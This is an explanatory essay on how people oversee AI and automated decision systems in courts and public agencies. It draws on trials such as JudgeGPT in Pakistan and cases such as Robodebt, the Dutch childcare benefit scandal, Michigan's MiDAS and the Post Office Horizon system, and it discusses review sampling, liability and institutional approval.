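When a judge asks JudgeGPT a question, a search program picks the ten most relevant passages from about 129,000 rulings and statutes. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes an answer, with footnotes that link to the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given. The project's organisers controlled the instructions and the collection of rulings and statutes, but OpenAI controlled the model. If OpenAI withdrew it, the courts could keep the collection but would need to test JudgeGPT again with a replacement model.

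The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus practical assignments. Judges learned to check answers against their sources, and the lecturers warned them that open-ended legal questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Judges who took this course used JudgeGPT more to summarise and improve text, and less for open-ended questions, than judges who had the tool but took only the general course on technology and law. The general course also covered the limits of AI, so the difference probably came from practice with the tool.

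#### More cases resolved

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that districts resolved 6.3% more cases a year when about 20% of their judges, a typical share, had received the tool and the training. That is 1,848 extra cases in a district that would otherwise resolve about 29,200.

The researchers made this estimate by comparing districts according to the share of judges who had joined the trained group in March 2024. They did not compare the three groups of judges, because the court records cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups started their courses in February 2025. They found similar trends in the districts beforehand, which supports the estimate, but comparing individual judges would provide stronger evidence.

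The gain also looks large given how little judges used the tool. If it came entirely from the fifth of judges who were trained, each of them resolved about 31% more cases. Yet they sent an average of just over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, while a typical judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month. That is roughly one prompt for every five cases. Judges may have used the tool on their slowest cases, but the figure deserves some caution until researchers have results for individual judges.

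#### How the researchers measured quality

Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could easily be due to chance. Other judges in the same district courts heard these appeals. It may take years to learn whether the High Courts reversed more of the decisions.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the courses. The opinions' length and readability barely changed, and their language showed little sign of new gender or religious bias. A GPT model then compared pairs of opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of pairs from trained judges, compared with 42% from judges without the tool. Because a GPT model might be biased towards prose that another GPT model had helped to write, two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of the pairs without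 knowing which opinion was which. They agreed with GPT 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

This is reasonable evidence that the opinions did not get worse as legal writing. But GPT and the lawyers compared the opinions with each other, not with the evidence in the case. They could have preferred an opinion that left out inconvenient testimony because it read more smoothly.

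#### What the chats reveal about oversight

The trial's main results do not include how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. The closest evidence is in the chat records. Judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, judges delegated substantive work, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little input of their own. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the tool's references and preserve human oversight.

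The chat records can't show whether a judge who asked for an order rewrote it completely or signed it unchanged. They suggest that training moved judges towards deciding first and then asking JudgeGPT to carry out the decision. This probably makes oversight easier, because a judge who asks a model to tidy her own paragraph knows what it is supposed to say. The courts also had good reason to want the tool if the true number of extra cases is at least half the estimate. People in Pakistan wait years for rulings, and the delay can seriously harm them even when the court makes no errors.

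### British evaluations have not tested the reviewers

Sargeant found seven public evaluations for 45 British justice tools. Government bodies produced three, academics produced three, and a supplier commissioned one. Developers say that people review the output of 17 of the tools and that nobody reviews the output of 10. It is unclear whether anyone reviews the output of the other 18.

None of the British evaluations Sargeant found examined whether human oversight of a tool in use was effective or sustainable, though agencies may have evaluations they have not published. Sargeant calls human oversight the principal safeguard, but the public evidence for it consists largely of what users say about themselves. When the Home Office asked caseworkers whether the asylum summaries had influenced their decisions, none of those interviewed thought so. Research on automation bias suggests that people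 are often poor judges of this, and the Home Office accepted that it would have to keep monitoring the risk.

Surveys about errors have a similar weakness. When the Department for Business and Trade tried Copilot, 43% of the staff who responded noticed no invented content and 22% noticed some. The survey recorded only what staff noticed, so it could not measure how many errors they missed. An agency could find out by deliberately leaving facts out of a set of summaries and counting how many of the omissions reviewers reported. This would take some staff time but would not require access to the supplier's code.

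Checking also uses up the time the software saves. Hertfordshire police tried a tool that wrote witness statements and found that it made neither calls nor reports any faster, because its invented content and poor storytelling needed so much correction. A supplier could fix those faults. In a small British interview study, which Sargeant also describes, the 12 judges worried that relying on summaries and drafts would weaken their ability to analyse a case, which would be harder to fix. If they are right, judges would gradually become worse at noticing what a summary had missed, though nobody has tested this.

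### An assistant that cites its evidence

A court issues a default judgment when the defendant never responds to the claim. With no opposing lawyer to notice an omission, the court's staff have to find any defect themselves. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 100 default judgments that a California court had granted to companies that buy old debts. The court should have required corrections in 37 cases, reduced the award in four and refused judgment altogether in another four.

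The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built an assistant that checks each claim against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it works in four steps:

1. A search retrieves the most relevant pages, usually four or ten from a file that averages 55.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
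3. Ordinary code looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find.
4. The model uses what is left to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation.

The reviewer can click each citation to open the original page with the passage highlighted. The third step removes invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one.

To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and had them review 12 cases each, with or without its help. Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 5.6%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table lists the five requirements with more than one defect in the test cases.

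| Requirement | Correct decisions, without and with the assistant | Defects caught, without and with the assistant | Number of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78%, 88% | 91%, 97% | 35 |
| Debtor's address | 86%, 91% | 75%, 67% | 24 |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90%, 90% | 58%, 95% | 19 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86%, 94% | 82%, 76% | 17 |
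| Record of who has owned the debt | 87%, 92% | 56%, 56% | 9 |

Much of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims when they had the assistant. They also caught slightly fewer defects in addresses and balances. That difference was at most two cases for each requirement and may well be due to chance, but a larger study should check it. A citation helps a reviewer check the passage the assistant found, but it doesn't reveal a contradictory passage on a page the search never retrieved, and a reviewer who finds the quotation convincing may stop looking.

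On the date of last payment, students who used the assistant were right 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the assistant alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. But on whether the sums matched, they were right only 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistant alone.

Court staff have more experience than the students but may have as little as four minutes per case, while the students had ten. The study lasted only four hours, too short for anyone to grow careless about checking a tool that is usually right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court before it adopts the assistant permanently.

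The design suits tasks with a fixed list of questions, which a witness statement doesn't have. A court could still use part of it by asking a model specific questions, such as where each witness places the defendant at nine o'clock, and requiring it to quote a supporting passage for every answer. The judge would then know what the model had searched for, but would still have to think of the right questions.

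Another option is to leave the original text in front of the reader. Sargeant describes an American experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time for legal tasks by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference to performance. Highlighting can draw attention to the wrong passages, but a passage it misses, such as an alibi, stays on the page, where the judge may still see it.

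Courts can also have judges think through a case before they turn to AI. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in judgments he has already drafted. Dominguez Braswell proposes software that prompts the judge to frame the issue before it offers any suggestions, then records her first view and shows it to her again later. This would make it easier to notice when an AI draft had changed her mind. But Dominguez Braswell warns that it might also make her less willing to revise her first view, and wants courts to test such designs before relying on them.

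## Whether human review can keep up with speed and volume

A judge can compare one AI summary with its file, but a benefits agency may issue thousands of decisions a week. Razmetaeva's argument that people cannot control software working on this scale amounts to a dilemma:

1. If officials check every output properly, the work takes about as long as deciding without AI.
2. If they check less than that, they do not control the system.
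3. An agency can therefore have the savings or the control, but not both.

For some tasks, such as finding what a summary of evidence has left out, checking the output can take as long as doing the work. Other checks are much faster. Confirming a claimant's address, for example, takes much less time than deciding the claim. Control also need not mean checking every output, a standard that agencies have never applied to their human staff. A manager with 50 caseworkers reads only some of their files, watches the complaints and appeals, and retrains people who keep getting things wrong.

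Razmetaeva could reply that software can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles, whereas 50 caseworkers each make their own. That makes a software fault more dangerous but also easier to find, since even a few files will probably contain it.

### What an hour of review achieves

In this example, with invented figures, an agency's software makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. The agency could use its reviewers in several ways.

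| What the reviewers do | Hours a year | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spend ten minutes on every decision and catch 80% of the errors | 16,700 | 4,000 |
| Spend one minute on every decision and catch 20% of the errors | 1,670 | 1,000 |
| Spend ten minutes on the riskiest tenth, which contains half the errors, and catch 80% of those | 1,670 | 2,000 |
| Spend half an hour on each of 400 decisions chosen at random | 200 | About 20 |

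The full review would occupy about ten people all year. The one-minute review also has a person check every decision, so it may be the easiest for an agency to defend in public, but in the same number of hours it corrects half as many errors as the targeted review. It could even add more errors than it removes. The two would be equal if hurried reviewers wrongly changed just over 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions.

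Targeted review works only if the agency knows roughly where the errors are. If the riskiest tenth contained less than a quarter of the errors, the one-minute review would correct more of them. Targeting also leaves 90,000 decisions unreviewed, with 2,500 errors among them. If the agency reviews only the cases the software flags as doubtful, it will miss the errors in cases the software rates as certain.

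A random sample covers that gap, because every decision has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find 20 errors in 400 decisions, the agency can put the error rate at 5%, give or take about two percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The reviewers need half an hour for each file because every error they miss makes the system seem more accurate than it is. But the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so an agency that issued ten million decisions a year could measure its error rate just as precisely with the same 400 files. Razmetaeva's argument therefore fails, at least for this purpose, because human review does not have to grow with the software's output.

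Sampling is much less likely to catch rare faults. *Green Left*, an activist newspaper, reported in *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) that an automated Australian system had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between 2022 and 2024. If a fault of that kind affected 964 decisions in a million, a random sample of 400 would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. The agency would do better to sample cancellations separately, since they are fewer and do the most damage.

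### What a wrongly refused claimant is owed

Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal that a system is faulty, but by itself it leaves about 4,980 of the 5,000 wrong decisions in place. If the software wrongly refused a woman housing benefit, she still can't pay her rent when the agency learns that the error rate is 5%.

Whether the sample eventually helps her depends on what caused the errors. If 15 of the 20 came from one badly translated rule, the agency could fix the rule and run all 100,000 decisions again. That would correct about 3,750 of them, nearly as many as the full review, with far less work. If a language model had left a different fact out of each file, there would be no rule to fix, and someone would have to reread the files.

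The claimant is owed a correct decision because the law entitles her to the benefit, however low the error rate is among other people. It is less clear that she is owed an official's check before the decision, since even the ten-minute check would miss one error in five. Reasons she can understand and, if she objects, a review by someone who can change the result would probably serve her better. Since many people never object, the agency should also look for her file when it discovers a fault that may have affected her.

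A right of review can exist without giving the reviewer power to correct a decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a current Australian arrangement in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If the system is at fault, the claimant may get the same wrong answer again.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these distinctions because the government abandoned a working system of targeted review. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), the Department of Human Services found about 300,000 discrepancies a year between tax records and declared incomes. The department rated them by risk and investigated roughly the top 20,000 by hand.

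Before 2016, an officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these didn't settle the matter, could use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that officers could estimate fortnightly income from the annual figure only after trying every possible way to find the actual amount. The new system, introduced in 2016, required recipients to find the records themselves and used the estimate if they didn't. The Ombudsman's staff call the decision to shift this task to recipients fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to obtain payroll data. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17.

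The estimate, known as income averaging, spread a person's earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. But Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

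An official who compared this bill with the tax record would have found no mistake, whether he had one minute or ten, because the arithmetic was right. Only her payslips would have revealed the problem, and the department had stopped collecting them. Robodebt therefore failed because reviewers lacked this information, not because they had too little time for each notice.

Many recipients could not supply it either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, reports that the department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact at all. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against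 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's net cost to the government at about A$565 million.

### What a sample would have shown

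In 2017 Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. It had not, so it could not say how many were wrong or by how much. He suggested that it test "a sizeable sample", including people who had never replied to the first letter. Under the old process, officers investigated 20,000 cases a year, so a sample of 400 would have taken them about a week.

Glenn's report lists five people whose combined debts fell from about A$16,200 to A$1,200 after reassessment, which was already a strong hint of what the department might find. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, so these cases couldn't establish an error rate, but they showed how badly averaging could go wrong.

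Two years later the Ombudsman relied heavily on a much weaker measure, the share of debts that were later reduced. Manthorpe (2019), in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, reported that this share had fallen from about 16% to 8%, and judged that the department had met the recommendation to limit over-recovery. But the department generally reduced a debt only after the person contacted it. If half of all debts had been wrong but only 16% of those had been reduced, the figure would also have been 8%. A random sample avoids this problem because it includes people who moved house, gave up or paid.

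Reviewers who check a sample also need the right standard. Glenn had concluded that the system's rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy, but the Royal Commission's findings contradict this. Reviewers who compared the 400 debts with those rules would have approved nearly all of them. They needed to compare the debts with what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

### What Dutch reviewers were told

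The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that an official manually reviewed high-scoring claims but received no information about why the model had scored them highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The model narrowed the work to a number of files that people could read, so volume was not the obstacle here. The official knew only that something about a file was supposed to be suspicious. She couldn't reject a bad reason because she couldn't tell whether the reason was a missing invoice or the parent's nationality. And if she searched flagged files more closely than other files, she would find more small mistakes in them, which would make the model look accurate.

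The authority could have exposed this by giving reviewers a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, with the flags hidden, and comparing the results. If mistakes had turned up about equally often in both groups, the flag would have been worthless. The authority could also have counted the flags by nationality.

But the model was only part of the scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The authority also demanded back whole years of benefit over small errors, because it read the law as requiring this. Reviewers who checked a sample of claims against the authority's own reading of the law would have marked those demands as correct, much as reviewers applying Robodebt's rules would have approved the averaged debts.

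### Why the warnings did not stop the schemes

Both governments learned that something was wrong without needing a sample. In the Netherlands, one of the tax authority's lawyers advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority the same year, but parents waited years longer for compensation.

According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, lawyers in Australia's social services department advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. By January 2017 the press was running many stories about false debts. The legal scholar Terry Carney pointed out in the *UNSW Law Journal* (2018) that the system raised a debt whenever a person could not disprove one. In August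 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging employers' figures in this way was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. Averaging continued as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

Money explains part of this. The budget package that contained Robodebt promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching incomes. Those savings depended on no longer having officers obtain payroll records. Razmetaeva's dilemma therefore applied to Robodebt, since checking each debt properly would have removed much of the reason for running the scheme. But that was a reason to abandon it or return to the riskiest 20,000 cases, and the department could have done either.

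The department also corrected individual cases in a way that let it keep using averaging. Tribunal members set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department complied in each case but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) estimates that the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. Hundreds of thousands of other people did not benefit from these corrections until a second case, Amato, led the court to declare that averaged income could not establish a debt.

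Razmetaeva is right that speed makes such delays more harmful. At its height the scheme sent out 20,000 letters a week, so the department would have sent another 120,000 before even a six-week study was finished. However, a public body decides how fast its software issues decisions. The department had begun with a limited release of about 1,000 cases and could have stayed at that level until it had checked a sample against payslips. Instead it moved to full volume without fixing known problems or properly evaluating its pilots.

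A sample would have made the fault harder to deny, but it would not have forced anyone to act on it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks that later Australian reforms protect individual rights better and show some promise against systemic harm, though this is untested, but that they do little about the more powerful structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

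## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a public body relies on a supplier's software and gets a decision wrong, people may blame someone morally and a court may hold someone liable. Someone also has to explain the decision to the person affected and correct it. Each of these responsibilities can fall on someone who had little control over the software.

The press may blame a caseworker for a score she could not check. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American airline pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does. Michelle Beebe had to help correct decisions at Michigan's unemployment agency that she had no part in. She came from Utah to run the agency after its software had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's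 unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Lack of control is a much better excuse in some of these situations than in others. Beebe's duty came with the job and implied no fault. Strict legal liability can also be fair, because it compensates the victim without a long argument about who knew what. Blaming a person for something she could not have prevented is much harder to defend.

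### The nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this kind of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the responsibility when an automated system fails, which protects the technology at the operator's expense. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of her work that this can happen by accident or by design.

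Ben Wagner (2019) describes the working conditions that put people in this position. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* he defines "quasi-automation" as adding a person merely to rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise fully automated system. One of his examples is border searches based on airline passenger records. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for when people higher up use a technology to obscure their own responsibility and avoid accounting for bad results.

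Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud-scoring tool, and a caseworker stops an honest claimant's payments because of a high score. Whether the caseworker is to blame depends on what she could have found out. If she had two minutes for the file and no reasons for the score, Wagner's description fits her, and the managers who set that pace deserve most of the blame. If she had time to read payslips in the file that disproved the score, she was careless, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse her too easily.

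She may escape blame in either case by pointing to the score, as Albright suggested Kentucky's bail judges could. Elish's account therefore seems to fit her less well than it fits a pilot, whom investigators can criticise for failing to take over.

A second caseworker sees a high score, believes the claimant's explanation and keeps paying him, but he turns out to be cheating. She didn't simply approve the score, and she controlled the decision, so neither account fits her neatly. She may have judged well on the evidence she had, since some people with high scores are honest. Her manager sees that the warning was correct, that she overrode it and that the agency lost money. She is probably more likely to face criticism than her colleague, who harmed an innocent person. If the agency punishes her, other caseworkers will learn to follow the score every time, and the agency will have created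 the quasi-automation that Wagner describes.

### What MiDAS did

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, the software sent that person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. The software could not determine intent, but if they did not reply, it recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

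It then demanded repayment, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Anyone who missed the 30-day appeal deadline could lose their tax refund and part of their wages. Many people learned of the accusation only when this happened, because they had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their online account or lived at the address on file.

The agency also used "income spreading", much like the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. It found that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and billed her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove the accusation was false.

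The error rate most often given for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from a review of about 22,000 fraud findings, according to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also reported that the state had checked only some of the cases. The state's final review does not support applying the figure to more than 60,000 findings, as Kohl does in *Automated Stategraft*. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported in 2017 that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that software had started and then referred to an investigator. Overall, it reversed about 70% of the findings it reviewed.

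In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The most common error was treating a mistake as fraud, which could multiply what they owed by five.

The investigators' 44% error rate is also very high for work that involved a person. Their cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much they helped. According to the court, staff who decided cases themselves had to apply the same "logic trees" as the software, which required a finding of fraud when someone failed to reply. A caseworker who followed these rules could not have corrected the error.

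### The claims against the companies

Five claimants sued agency officials and three companies in 2017 under a federal law that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state. One company, SAS, left the case in 2020. Its own lawyers, BSP (2020), report that the court found neither SAS nor its software was involved in the claimed injuries.

FAST Enterprises had adapted its commercial product for the agency and trained the staff. FAST argued that the agency wrote the logic trees and that the company only built what the state ordered. Judge David Lawson replied that "just following orders" had not been a respected defence since the Second World War, and that there had been many reasons to question these orders. When FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights, Lawson quoted an earlier appeal ruling that "MiDAS did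 not create itself."

The evidence about CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency and managed the project, is more mixed. CSG recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire state the accusation clearly, but the agency did neither. However, CSG also proposed income spreading, urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and helped write the request for bids, which called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

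In a second ruling in 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found enough evidence against both companies for the claims to continue. A supplier can be a legal cause of the harm even though the agency made the final decision, if the agency's wrongful decisions were foreseeable. Judge Lawson rejected the companies' argument that they were not acting for the state in one sentence, which referred to his 2020 ruling. That ruling had mainly described how closely the companies worked with the agency, so other judges will find little reasoning to follow on this point.

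On appeal, the Sixth Circuit majority in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gave two agency supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. None of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had collected old overpayments months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal, and the majority knew of no earlier case that clearly condemned this. The majority agreed that it made no sense to let a program decide what people had intended. Judge Alice Batchelder dissented and would have let a jury decide whether the supervisors were responsible.

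The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when that ruling came, six years after the case began. Lawson had also refused to let the claimants represent everyone MiDAS had accused, so a victory over the companies would have compensated only four people.

### Should suppliers count as part of the state?

The American constitution mostly restrains governments, not private companies. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that this leaves a gap when a state buys its decision-making software. Many state governments have responded to legal challenges by disclaiming knowledge of their own systems, while the supplier says that it is a private business. Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat developers as state actors if their AI systems directly influence government decisions. They rely on three existing tests:

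- **Public function:** the company does work that traditionally belongs to the government. Deciding who has committed benefit fraud is a good candidate.
- **Compulsion:** the state made the company act as it did. FAST's defence that it followed the agency's instructions seems to help the claimants here.
- **Joint participation:** the company and the state acted together. This fits MiDAS best, since staff from the agency and both companies worked on the project side by side.

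The MiDAS case supports the argument that a supplier can be too deeply involved in a public decision to count as an outsider. But treating the companies as more than outsiders did little for the claimants by itself. They still had to prove that the companies caused a violation of their rights, and they had to pay for years of litigation.

Holding suppliers liable also raises a question of fairness. Companies that act for the state do not receive qualified immunity, although they may argue that they relied in good faith on the law at the time. FAST could therefore pay for rules that the agency wrote, while the officials who approved them pay nothing. Liability would be easier to justify for CSG, which had recommended some of the worst features, than for a programmer who had only coded them. The case for liability is also weaker for the maker of a general-purpose language model, which may not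 know that an agency uses its product to decide claims.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British courts convicted hundreds of people on evidence from a supplier's software. The state-owned Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. The supplier, ICL, later took the name of its owner, Fujitsu. Horizon was not AI, but its users could not check the figures it produced.

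When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, who ran the branch as a small business. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud and false accounting. These cases and those brought by other prosecutors led to more than 900 convictions. The subpostmasters fit Elish's description closely, because they were liable for the figures but could not see the data behind them. Fujitsu's engineers had access to that data, knew of bugs that caused false shortfalls, and could change branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu employees also gave evidence for the prosecution.

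A legal presumption made the defendants' position worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it had not. A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption, but the best evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which defendants rarely saw.

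In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation insisted its data was accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The first volume covered the harm and compensation, and left the detailed allocation of blame for later.

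Fujitsu told MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Restoring the old rule would be awkward because so much evidence now comes from computers, including every text message and digital photograph. A narrower rule could require proof of reliability only where the software is the source of the accusation, as Horizon was.

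Such a rule would have done little for people in Michigan, because proof that a computer works properly does not show that its instructions are lawful. According to Kohl, the supplier maintained that MiDAS was working as the state intended, and it seems to have been right about the logic trees.

### What a public body can answer for

A public body that pays a company to do its work keeps its legal duty, and on this view it should answer for the supplier's mistakes as if they were its own. The person harmed then has one opponent, backed by public money, and doesn't have to find out which contractor designed which form.

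The separate case against the state of Michigan shows the advantage. Michigan's highest court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating the state constitution. Legislators set aside $20 million within months, according to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). The settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, for an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that claimants would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them.

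The remedy was still incomplete. Kohl, who represented some of the accused, writes that the agency kept collecting from people who had missed the appeal deadline, because it considered those decisions final. Taxpayers, who had no control over MiDAS, also paid for the remedy.

Making the state pay was clearly right in Michigan, since the agency controlled the logic trees and could switch off the automatic decisions, as it did in August 2015. That argument is harder to apply when a public body cannot inspect or change what it bought. Suppose a hidden bug will cost claimants £10 million and the supplier could fix it for £1 million. An agency that must compensate the claimants would pay for the repair, but only if it knew about the bug. A supplier that knows about the bug but bears none of the £10 million loss has little financial reason to disclose it.

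The public body should therefore answer to the person harmed, and the supplier should answer for faults it caused or concealed. The public body could recover the compensation from the supplier if their contract allowed it, or the law could let victims sue the supplier directly. The European Commission proposed a directive to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but AIhub reports that the proposal has been withdrawn.

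Neither route excuses a public body for using a tool it cannot understand. The Post Office did not know everything Fujitsu knew, but it had years of complaints from its own subpostmasters and could have stopped prosecuting them. An agency that cannot explain a decision, or get the supplier to explain it, can still withdraw it and have a person decide again from the original evidence.

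## Oversight by institutions, and publicly run AI

If an agency rejects a bad system before using it, the question of who is liable for the system's mistakes does not arise. Green therefore wants governments to rely less on the official who reviews each output and more on institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify a system in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve that justification before the agency could use the system.

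Part of Green's case would hold even if people caught errors reliably. A perfect reviewer would make an algorithm's results more accurate, but critics of facial recognition and predictive policing think those uses are unjust however accurate they are. Good human oversight could even make such uses harder to oppose, because the agency could point to it as a safeguard.

### One purchase under Green's proposal

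Suppose a city's housing office wants to buy software that picks out benefit claims in which the claimant has probably understated their income. With invented figures, the purchase might go like this:

1. The office checks for red lines, meaning uses that are unacceptable at any level of accuracy. Comparing wages with declared income crosses none, but the supplier also offers a score based partly on nationality, and the office rules that out.
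2. It asks how much discretion the decision needs. Noticing a gap between two figures needs very little. Deciding whether the claimant meant to cheat needs a lot, so the office leaves that to caseworkers and drops the supplier's automatic fraud label.
3. It tests whether the software is trustworthy. For Green this means accurate and fair at this particular task, and open to inspection, including the code and training data. On 2,000 closed files, the software is right 90% of the time.
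4. It tests the software and the staff together, starting with lay volunteers, who are a cheap way to find design faults. Caseworkers then decide 88% of files correctly without the software and 87% with it. The office changes the screen so that they record a provisional decision before seeing the software's advice, and the figure rises to 92%.
5. It publishes these results, along with a plan for tracking overrides and checking them for racial disparities.
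6. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes. Green takes this step from a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

For state and federal agencies, Green would replace the council vote with the notice-and-comment procedure that agencies already follow when they make rules.

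Many buyers would have stopped at step 3, since software that is right 90% of the time looks better than staff who manage 88%. Step 4 shows that the first version would not have helped. It is also fairly cheap. With 500 decisions in each group, the margin of error on the difference between 88% and 92% is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.037

The improvement of four percentage points is therefore just large enough to be convincing. Three groups of 500 decisions, at 15 minutes per decision, would take 375 hours, or about ten weeks of work for one person.

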